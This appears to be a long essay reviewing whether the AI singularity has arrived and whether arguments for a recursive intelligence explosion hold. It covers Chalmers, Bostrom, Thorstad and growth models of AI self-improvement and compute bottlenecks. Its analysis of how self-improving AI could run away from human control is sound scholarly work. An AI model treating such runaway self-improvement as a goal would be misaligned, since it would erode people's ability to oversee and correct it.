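Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind, claimed less. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he said in May that humanity was "standing in the foothills of the singularity". That remark is compatible with most of the definitions, but he did not say that any of them had been met. In August he gave up day-to-day control of the lab to concentrate on the future of AGI.

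According to Kahn, Clark meant that AI speeds up science to a pace that people struggle to follow. This resembles the milder position Vinge adopted in 1998, that progress would become harder to understand. Clark's version would satisfy a weak version of the prediction horizon, for observers who can't keep up. It doesn't require superintelligence, which Vinge considered essential, or machines that improve themselves.

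The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that the executives should not be taken seriously because "none of them has actually defined what they mean". That criticism is fair to Musk, but less so to Clark. The Week also quotes Marcus's view that "no matter how you slice it", the singularity has not arrived. He argued that there is no age of abundance, that employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI are quietly rehiring people, and that humans could still switch the systems off. The first two points count against the kind of accelerating change that transforms the economy. The third concerns control, which is not one of Sandberg's nine meanings, although Vinge did expect a runaway "beyond any hope of control". None of the three shows whether AI is speeding up AI research, so Marcus's evidence does not address every meaning of the term. He doubts that there will be a single moment that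 later generations call the singularity, and does not expect one this decade.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, objected to the comparison itself in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026). The Week quotes them as saying there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". They argued that AI is far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others that any child can do, but we imagine a mind behind its words because it talks like us. They saw the Hugging Face break-in as a failure of security governance at OpenAI, not as a sign of emerging superintelligence.

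If they are right, "smarter than human" has no single meaning, which is a problem for any definition based on superintelligence. It is less of a problem for definitions based on an intelligence explosion, because a system could speed up AI research while failing at things that children find easy. *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), a University of Sydney summary of their view, adds that AI cannot yet learn "on the run" or make itself smarter. These limits are relevant to an intelligence explosion, but they don't rule out a slower loop in which a finished model helps engineers build the next one.

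Bostrom was more cautious than either side. He told Business Insider, in remarks that The Week reprinted, that people might not know when they had entered the singularity. Someone who falls into a black hole crosses the event horizon and is cut off from the rest of the universe forever, yet "everything still seems the same as before". His comparison is about being unable to get back out, whereas Vinge's wall corresponds to outsiders being unable to see into a black hole. A society could pass Bostrom's point of no return while its future remained fairly predictable. If Bostrom is right, the normality of daily life in 2026 is poor evidence against Altman, but Altman cannot know that he has crossed the horizon either. Self-improvement is easier to check, and Bostrom saw only "first stirrings" of it. He compared working with current systems to having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always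 their first day at the job", because the systems still lacked continual learning.

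## Does the argument from self-improving machines go through?

The intelligence explosion has the most explicit argument of any version of the singularity. Good gave that argument in a few sentences in 1965, and academic philosophers mostly ignored it for the next 45 years. David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, then set it out as numbered premises in *The Singularity* (2010). The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so anyone who rejects it has to say which premise is wrong. The last premise assumes that a smarter designer will always produce a proportionately smarter design. Nobody has shown that this holds for AI or, in published objections, that it fails.

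### Chalmers's three premises

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, which Chalmers defines as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

The time scale is deliberately loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

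Each premise also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motives. People might ban the research, or a machine might decide that building its successor is against its interests. Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely to stop the process. He keeps the definition narrow because if anything that prevented superintelligence counted as a defeater, he would only be claiming that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it.

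Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it, copying its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have it, should be able to do so faster. Critics such as the physicist Roger Penrose hold that thinking depends on physical processes that no ordinary computer can carry out. Chalmers answers that the AI doesn't have to be an ordinary computer. If brains exploit unusual physics, engineers could build machines that exploit it too. This reply does not answer critics who believe that something non-mechanical drives behaviour. Chalmers finds little evidence for their view but does not regard the matter as settled.

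The second premise depends on people first reaching human-level AI by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't refine the process to produce ever more intelligent children. Brain emulation may have the same limitation, since copying a brain more accurately doesn't make it smarter. Machine learning, the method developers use today, is more promising because engineers can usually improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

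### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers supports the third premise by turning Good's reasoning into a step-by-step proof. Suppose that humans score 100 on some scale of intelligence and the best machine they can build scores 110. If design ability rises at least in proportion to intelligence, that machine can build one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, which scores at least 121. The next scores at least 133, and after 49 generations the score has risen more than a hundredfold.

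These steps assume that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and says that denying it is an opponent's most promising move. If a 10% gain in intelligence led to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, self-improvement could continue forever without an explosion. Each machine would be smarter than its designer, but the total gain would never exceed about 21%.

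The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence. The argument also doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity, and Chalmers restates it with two capacities. The first, such as programming ability, must be self-amplifying, so that systems with more of it can build systems with proportionately more again. The second is whatever people care about, such as the ability to do science, and it has to rise when the first rises far enough. This version largely avoids Riemer and Peter's complaint that humans and machines can't be ranked on a single scale, because one self-amplifying skill is enough to start the process. But it also requires showing that the second capacity would rise with the first, since programming ability might explode without any gain in wisdom or the ability to make peace.

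Chalmers offers little direct evidence for proportionality. He suggests that a 10% gain in the relevant abilities would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10%. His example is Alan Turing, whose design ability he considers only somewhat greater than an average person's, but who designed a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, finds two faults with this example in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). It comes from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence of what happens after many rounds of improvement. It also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. I think Thorstad is right on both points. The proof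 needs proportionality to hold at every step, but the example makes it believable only at one moment in history.

In *The singularity*, Chalmers (2012) replied to the 26 contributions to a journal symposium on his earlier paper. He kept to his conclusion that superintelligent systems will exist within centuries unless specific defeating conditions hold, but was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis. Thorstad's paper attacked that assumption in detail twelve years later.

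### Bostrom's formula

Nick Bostrom offered a different way to think about the same question in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If both stay constant, intelligence rises in a straight line. If recalcitrance stays constant but the system does its own design work, so that optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also falls as intelligence rises, growth is hyperbolic.

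Bostrom's own example describes hyperbolic growth. He imagines a system that has been doubling in capacity every 18 months and has just begun to contribute as much to its own design as its developers do. Its next doubling takes 7.5 months. After 17.9 months its capacity has grown a thousandfold, and at 18 months the equation makes it infinite.

The formula can't show that any of this will happen, because it defines speed as effort divided by recalcitrance, the effort needed per unit of improvement. The argument depends on whether recalcitrance falls. Bostrom based that assumption on Moore's law, supposing that capacity had doubled regularly under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that effort was far from constant. By one economic estimate, it took 18 times as much research to keep Moore's law going in 2014 as in 1971. On those figures recalcitrance rose, and if it keeps rising, Bostrom's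 formula doesn't even give exponential growth.

Bostrom had other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Engineers could quickly simplify the first brain emulation, feed a system more data (such as the whole Library of Congress) or run it on better hardware. Thorstad accepts that such gains are plausible but sees no reason why they should continue for long. Bostrom also suggested that a single software insight might be all that is missing, or that a system might start improving quickly once its general reasoning became good enough to apply to itself. Thorstad regards these two suggestions as restatements of the hypothesis, which seems fair, though either could still be true.

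### Multiplying the probabilities

The physicist Michael Nielsen tried to work out what someone who can't settle such disputes should believe. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, splits Vinge's scenario into three events: people build human-level computers within 100 years (A), those computers rapidly and repeatedly make themselves more intelligent (B), and the world becomes unrecognisable (C). Since C requires B and B requires A, the probabilities multiply:

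p(C) = p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given B)

A reader might think human-level AI is very likely (0.8), doubt that it would rapidly improve itself (0.3), and give even odds that such improvement would transform the world beyond recognition (0.5). Her probability for the singularity would then be 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.12, or 12%. Thorstad's objections all concern the chance of rapid self-improvement. If she reads them and lowers that figure to 0.1, her probability for the singularity falls to 4%.

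Nielsen considers anything from 0.1 to 0.9 reasonable for each of the first two terms, and 0.2 to 0.9 for the third. Multiplying the three terms gives a probability between 0.2% and about 73%, with a moderate range of roughly 1% to 50%. He rules out lower figures because he thinks nobody understands brains or AI well enough to be so confident. Chalmers argued in 2012 that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having about a hundred people think hard about it.

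The floor of 0.2% partly reflects how Nielsen divided the scenario. Suppose a sceptic splits B into "the machines can improve themselves" and "the improvements keep coming", and gives each a probability of 0.1. Each figure is within Nielsen's limits, but together they give B a probability of 0.01, which he would call overconfident. Thorstad also thinks that a sustained period of hyperfast growth would be so unusual that we should start by giving it a low probability and raise that only on strong evidence, whereas Nielsen asks for deep insight from anyone who assigns a very low probability.

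AI researchers as a group are closer to Nielsen. In the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers rated the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was a 41–60% chance that the argument is broadly correct, the same as in earlier rounds since 2016. Researchers gave lower odds when asked about an outcome rather than an argument. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), their median estimate was a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of AI that can match humans at every task.

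### Do better ideas become too hard to find?

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes only the claim that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. That claim is stronger than Chalmers's conclusion. If machine intelligence grew by a steady 10% a year, it would rise a hundredfold in 48 years, which meets Chalmers's standard of "within decades" even though the growth rate never increases. Some of Thorstad's objections therefore count more against Bostrom's 18 months than against Chalmers.

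Thorstad's first objection is that researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each later one takes more work. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. In rich countries, spending on agricultural research rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not change this, because the difficulty comes from the problems themselves. Even a slight decline in research productivity would become severe over many cycles of self-improvement.

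The best reply accepts all of that. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents an economic model in which every improvement in AI takes more research effort than the one before. The model still produces an explosion if better AI increases the supply of research effort faster than the difficulty grows. This condition holds when a single number is above 1. If the number is 1.2, a 10% increase in cumulative research raises the growth rate by about 2%, whereas at 0.8 the same increase lowers it by about 2%.

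Thorstad's historical cases don't settle whether AI is above or below 1. Better drugs don't discover further drugs, and chip companies had to hire the extra researchers who kept Moore's law going, whereas a self-improving AI would do the research itself. The objection succeeds against anyone who assumes constant difficulty, as Chalmers's 10% steps do, but it can't rule out an explosion without a measurement for AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that good estimates for frontier AI are hard to obtain.

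### Would a bottleneck stop the process?

An algorithm can't run faster than its slowest part allows. If nine-tenths of a program's running time goes to steps that engineers can speed up without limit, and the rest to steps they can't speed up at all, the whole program can become at most ten times faster. Thorstad takes this point from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues and applies it to AI progress as a whole. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and it isn't plausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

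Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, uses a simulation to make the same worry more precise. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models discovery as a search through hypotheses, most of which lead nowhere. A more intelligent agent is better at choosing which one to test, but each test takes just as long. If one hypothesis in ten is useful, an agent that spots the best one 10% of the time and otherwise guesses will choose well in 19% of its tests. An agent that spots it 90% of the time will choose well in 91%, so being nine times better at spotting makes progress less than five times as fast. Even an agent that always chose correctly needed 902 units of time when tests were physical and slow, compared with 9.4 when they were digital and a hundred times quicker.

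This result follows partly from Luuk's model, in which no agent can invent a faster test. Real scientists regularly do, and a superintelligence presumably would too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar reply to bottleneck arguments in general, arguing that even fields that depend heavily on equipment and experiments could often make dramatic progress with an enormous increase in cognitive labour. That is plausible for many fields, but there may be exceptions, and on Thorstad's argument a single exception is enough to create a bottleneck if self-improvement depends on that field.

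He does overstate what a bottleneck would do. He argues in detail that it would slow self-improvement, but claims in his summary that a single bottleneck could halt an intelligence explosion. A slowdown would rule out a takeoff measured in days, but it is a much weaker objection to one measured in decades. Bottlenecks are also weakest for software that AI systems can write and test on existing computers, as Luuk concedes, and strongest for new chips, medicines and materials. An intelligence explosion in software could therefore come long before it affected those other fields.

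### How close are the physical limits?

Every exponential process in nature eventually runs out of some resource it needs. Thorstad's example is again Moore's law. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Packing more of them onto a chip takes more power and produces more heat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. He expects any other route to better AI to meet similar limits, and growth to slow while engineers look for ways around them.

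Chalmers had answered this in advance. He agrees that most feedback loops in nature stop because resources run out, and that physics rules out infinite intelligence, but his argument requires only that the limit lie above superintelligence. He thinks it unlikely that evolution happened to stop close to that limit, and he expects known energy sources to last for many generations of machines, which would also find new ones.

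The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued that limits on computation would restrict recursive self-improvement however clever the system became. Some of these limits are mathematical and don't depend on resources. Checkers, for example, is a solved game. Perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and greater intelligence could not improve on a program that already plays perfectly. But most of what people want from AI, such as science or engineering, is nowhere near solved in this sense, so limits like these show that a ceiling exists but not how high it is.

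Neither side has estimated how high that ceiling is, so the dispute remains open. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because Chalmers counts a shortage of resources as a defeater. If energy or money ran out before machines reached superintelligence, his argument would still hold, since he predicts superintelligence only in the absence of defeaters. But it would be of little use to anyone who wants to know what will happen.

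### Does capability keep up with computing power?

Thorstad's last objection is that exponential growth in computing power may produce only linear growth in intelligence, in which case an intelligence explosion would need inputs to grow at an almost unimaginable speed. He cites a study by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips also rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which hardly anyone believes.

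Whether the argument works depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers pointed out that for any measure on which it works, there is almost certainly another, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. The Elo rating in chess, for example, is logarithmic. A 400-point lead gives a player ten-to-one odds of winning, and an 800-point lead gives hundred-to-one odds. Steady growth in rating points is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a measure that shows consistent exponential improvement, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had offered a plausible one. The odds of winning at chess would qualify, but they don't measure the ability to design AI.

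The objection works against anyone who infers intelligence from hardware trends, as Bostrom did with Moore's law and as Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power encourages people to do. It is weaker against the argument from self-improvement. That argument depends on how much better a system's successors become when the system itself becomes a better designer, which neither transistor counts nor weather forecasts measure.

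Chalmers also answers the objection about diminishing returns by arguing that machines could become much faster without becoming much more intelligent. A modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. He treats this "speed explosion" as logically independent of an intelligence explosion, so either could happen without the other.

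### Can a model improve by training on its own output?

Thorstad's objections would apply to any self-improving system. Hector Zenil, a computer scientist at King's College London, and his colleagues examine one way AI might improve itself. Language models can now produce unlimited text, including training examples for their successors. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue that this alone doesn't complete Good's loop.

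A language model is a probability distribution over text. If developers train a successor only to predict text that the current model has written, the successor's average error has two parts. The first is the unpredictability of the current model's text, which training cannot change. The second is the difference between the two models' distributions, which is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. Perfect training would therefore make the successor an exact copy of the current model, with no improvement.

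Imperfect training can make things worse. In the simplest case, each generation learns only from a sample of N outputs from the previous one. Rare outputs disappear by chance, and nothing in the loop brings them back, so the diversity of the outputs shrinks on average by a fraction 1/N each generation. With samples of 100, half the diversity is gone after about 69 generations.

A surprisingly small amount of outside information prevents this. Zenil and colleagues consider a model that mixes a share of real data into each round. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the model's original error disappears even though the shares shrink towards zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, they shrink too quickly, and half of the error remains. The total correction over time matters more than the share in any one round.

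They also ran a small experiment with 48 hidden rules, each of which generated a sequence of zeros and ones. A program saw the first eight digits of a sequence and then had 14 rounds to work out the rule. When it accepted its own predictions as evidence, it ended with 54% accuracy on later digits, close to chance, and found one of the 48 rules. When it received true digits at randomly chosen positions, it reached 99% accuracy and found 42 rules. When it could choose which digits to check, it found all 48. The program's beliefs were perfectly consistent with the evidence it had accepted in all three conditions, so consistency didn't show whether it was getting closer to the right rule. The design nearly guaranteed this result, because the program received no new facts about the sequence in the first condition. The experiment illustrates the argument but doesn't test whether large language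 models behave this way.

The argument applies only to some forms of self-improvement:

| How the system improves | What decides whether a change is better | Does the argument apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A successor learns only to reproduce the current model's output | Nothing outside the model | Yes |
| A similar model judges the output before training | Agreement between related models | Largely, because the judge may share the model's errors |
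| A system plays chess or Go against itself | The rules of the game | No |
| A system writes programs or proofs | Test results or a proof checker | No |
| A system redesigns AI software and runs experiments on it | Measured performance | No, provided the measurements track real ability |

Good and Chalmers had in mind a machine that designs better machines, not one that imitates itself. Zenil and colleagues accept this. Their paper's subtitle says that self-improvement and the singularity "Are Not Near Without Symbolic Model Synthesis", but they give no date or probability for either. Symbolic model synthesis here means building explicit models, such as programs or equations, and testing them. They allow that a neural network could do this, and they write that some frontier systems, including Fable and Astra, are no longer purely statistical language models. The paper also reports measurements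 of 26 other language models, but these mainly concern whether the models approximate an ideal method of prediction, not whether AI can improve AI.

The harder case for believers in an explosion, which the table can't settle, is a system that keeps getting better at science or at designing AI. The rules of chess stay the same however well a program plays, but such a system will eventually need better tests, and if it writes them itself, it can raise its score without raising its ability. Zenil and colleagues suspect that keeping the tests independent may be harder than thinking of improvements. Chalmers's proof assumes that each machine builds a better successor if it is able to. In practice, the machine or its developers must also be able to tell which of many candidates is best, and when that takes a slow experiment, the checking can limit the pace of improvement.

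## Under what conditions does self-improvement run away mathematically?

Self-improvement accelerates if each improvement speeds up research by more than it adds to the work needed for the next one. Researchers have modeled this mathematically since the 1980s. Their equations give an exact threshold for runaway growth, but whether AI exceeds it depends on a few numbers that are hard to measure.

### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

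In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff uses two equations to model what would happen once machines as capable as human computer scientists became cheap. In these equations, c is the size of the research community, counting both people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. People spend money on new machines at a rate R, so the community grows at the rate dc/dt = Rx. The percentage growth rate of x is proportional to c. Solomonoff sets the constant of proportionality so that x would double every four years if the community stayed at its starting size, which matches the trend he assumed.

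Together these equations make c grow at a rate roughly proportional to c², so c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive R. That date is 4.6 years away if one year's spending at the starting prices would buy as much research capacity as the whole human community has. It is 11.1 years away with a tenth of that spending and 21.5 with a hundredth. Cutting spending a hundredfold thus makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback.

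Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that his equations break down near that date. He still thought that in the middle case the community could grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years and then produce a century's worth of inventions in a year. But in his equations c passes 100 only about six weeks before it becomes infinite, so this forecast requires the equations to hold until almost that date. The critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper, and he admitted that for technologies nobody had yet discovered, he had only faith based on past performance.

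Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, simplifies the model in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026). He assumes that AI does all the research behind Moore's law, so every doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the researchers. If the first doubling takes two years, computer speed follows the hyperbolic curve described earlier and becomes infinite at year 4. The table shows what happens under different assumptions. Its numbers are illustrative and were calculated, not measured.

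| Labour needed for each doubling | Successive doubling times in years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same as for the last | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 … | Infinite at year 4 |
| 1.5 times the last | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 … | Infinite at year 8 |
| 2 times the last | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | Exponential |
| 2.5 times the last | 2, 2.5, 3.13, 3.91 … | Slower than exponential, never infinite |
| Same as for the last, but no doubling can take under three months | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 … | Exponential after the first few doublings, at 16-fold a year |

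In the second row, each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, but the researchers are twice as fast, so it takes 75% as long. The times add up to 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 years. Ideas can therefore get steadily harder to find without preventing a runaway. In the fourth row, each doubling takes 25% longer than the last, so the total time grows without limit.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) reaches a similar result with fewer symbols. He assumes that each added unit of knowledge W multiplies computer speed V by a fixed factor, so that V = exp(W). If humans add knowledge at a steady rate, V grows exponentially, as under Moore's law. If computers produce the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, then dW/dt = V and V becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil's small 2001 model has the same feedback but gives only exponential growth,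 because it assumes that knowledge adds to computing power instead of multiplying it.

Moravec later found that a singularity doesn't require Moore's law to be exponential. Ord explains this using machine generations. Suppose the first generation takes two years to design its successor, and the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first. The design times are then 2, 0.5, 0.22, 0.125 years and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the times are 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5 years and so on, and their sum grows without limit. Machines then still get exponentially faster, but they never reach a singularity. The boundary lies just above n, at a speed-up of roughly n log(n) log(log(n)) and so on.

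### The returns exponent

Most recent models start from the equation dA/dt = kA^r, where A is some measure of AI capability, k is a constant and r is the returns exponent. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(r−1), which falls as A rises if r is below 1, stays constant if r is 1 and rises if r is above 1.

Solving the equation gives the full curve. If A starts at 1 and r is not 1, then

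A^(1−r) = 1 + (1 − r)kt

For r below 1, the right-hand side rises steadily and A grows as a power of time. With r = ½, for example, A grows quadratically, as (1 + kt/2)². For r = 1, A grows exponentially, as e^(kt). For r above 1, the left-hand side is 1 divided by a positive power of A. The right-hand side falls to zero at t = 1/((r − 1)k), so A goes to infinity at that time.

Any exponent above 1 is enough for runaway growth. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, writes the exponent as (n + 1)/n and finds that growth becomes infinite at t = n, in units where k = 1. The singularity therefore comes at t = 1 for an exponent of 2 and at t = 100 for an exponent of 1.01.

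Small differences in r are hard to see early on. If k is 0.5, A at first grows at a continuous rate of 50% a year. After four years, A is 7.4 if r is 1 and 9.3 if r is 1.1. The two curves can be easy to confuse in noisy data, but only the one with r at 1.1 ever becomes infinite, which happens 16 years later.

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. A hyperbola would probably stop matching actual growth sooner than an exponential would, but it could still describe most of the rise in capability, since so much of that rise comes near the end.

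### Diminishing returns when AI does the research

Hal Finney soon objected to Moravec's first equations. Writing on an email list in 1999, he thought knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power, because returns would diminish and large numbers of computers and people would be hard to coordinate. *Re: Hans Moravec*, a follow-up message, argued that a more serious problem was that such exercises were in effect trying to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth.

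Economists did have a model that included both of Finney's effects. Charles Jones published it in 1995, and its central equation, in Ord's notation, is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ the productivity of each one. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 0.7, doubling their number raises their combined output by only 62%, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β, which is above 0, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology improves. If β is 0.5 and technology improves fourfold, the same researchers produce half the percentage growth they did before.

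A fixed number of researchers therefore can't keep technology growing exponentially. Jones explained its steady growth by the growth of the population, which supplied more and more researchers. AI could supply them much faster. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software and C the available computing power. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is C times A, since software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing L with CA gives

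dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C held constant, this is the earlier equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β, meaning that adding researchers speeds progress more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it. With λ = 0.7, r is 1.2 if β is 0.5 and 0.8 if β is 0.9. Thorstad's objection that ideas become harder to find amounts to saying that β is large, but it rules out hyperbolic growth only if β is at least as large as λ.

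This equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, while each AI researcher stays as intelligent as before. Ord sees it as something of a lower bound on what might happen, because AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent, which nobody has a good equation for.

### Eth and Davidson's estimates

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) try to estimate whether progress in software alone would keep accelerating if AI systems could do all the work of AI research on a fixed stock of hardware. They use r for a different quantity, the number of times software capacity doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, which equals λ/β in Jones's notation.

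Both versions have the same threshold, because λ/β is above 1 exactly when 1 + λ − β is, but their values differ. With λ = 0.7, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the exponent from 1.2 to 1.6 and the ratio from 1.4 to 7. So a ratio of 3 or 4 doesn't mean that growth is proportional to the third or fourth power of A, which is impossible in Jones's model. Below, "returns ratio" means λ/β.

Researchers can estimate the ratio before AI does any of the research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson take most of their estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and consider image recognition the most relevant field. Its central estimate is 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4, so the true ratio could be below the threshold. The central estimates in other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear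 programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

These figures leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as giving it tools, and they count gains in efficiency but not new abilities. Eth and Davidson think correcting each omission might double the ratio, which brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers' computing power grew during the years the data cover. Some of the progress may have come from larger experiments, which would not be possible if hardware stayed fixed.

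The final range depends much more on judgement than the 1.4 for image recognition does. Even the 1.4 depends on the assumption that the number of people publishing in the field is a good measure of research effort. Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60% if hardware is fixed and people don't intervene to slow it down. They give these numbers reluctantly because they worry that readers will take them too literally.

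The threshold also doesn't separate fast from slow progress, at least at first. Suppose software capacity takes one month to double when AI takes over the research. With a returns ratio of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but capacity still grows about thirtyfold within a year. Eth and Davidson guess that leading AI systems were already improving at roughly this rate, counting better hardware and higher spending. With a ratio of 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and doublings keep getting shorter until growth reaches some physical limit. Ratios just below and just above 1 would be harder to tell apart.

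In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden develop this into a simulation derived from the same family of growth models. It has separate parameters for the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to research and the distance between current software and its ultimate limits.

### Could a shortage of computing power stop it?

The exponent 1 + λ − β is based on the assumption that more AI researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. AI research needs both researchers to think of ideas and computing power to run the experiments that test them. If a laboratory has enough chips for 100 experiments a month and every result requires one, a million extra researchers can choose better experiments but can't produce more than 100 results a month.

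Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. σ is the percentage by which firms raise their use of computing power per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and plentiful labour can largely replace scarce computing power. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one holds back the whole process.

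Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale worked out what this means for self-improvement. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), the condition for explosive growth with fixed hardware depends on σ:

| Substitution | Condition for a runaway, in Jones's notation | Example with λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ greater than β | Runaway |
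| σ equal to 1, with labour as half the research input | λ/2 greater than β | No runaway |
| σ below 1 | β below 0 | No runaway |

The last condition requires ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. A constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

They then estimated σ from how computing power per employee changed at four AI companies as wages rose relative to the price of computing. The 27 observations, each for one company in one year, cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023.

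The first specification uses labour and raw computing power as the inputs to research and gives σ = 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. The second replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

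The two results differ because they use different prices. Computing became much cheaper relative to labour, and companies shifted a larger share of their spending to it, as buyers do when they use something cheaper to replace something else. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. Measured by that price, companies were spending a larger share on something that had become more expensive, as people do when they can't replace it.

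The data can't establish which specification is right. If raw computing power were the correct input, adding the size of the largest training runs to the regression shouldn't change the estimate, but it changes it completely, which counts against the first specification. The second relies on an assumption about research computing power, because the companies don't publish how much they use. Based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the share changed.

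The first estimate also depends heavily on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing. When they calculated it differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but in their model a value below 1 makes the inputs complements.

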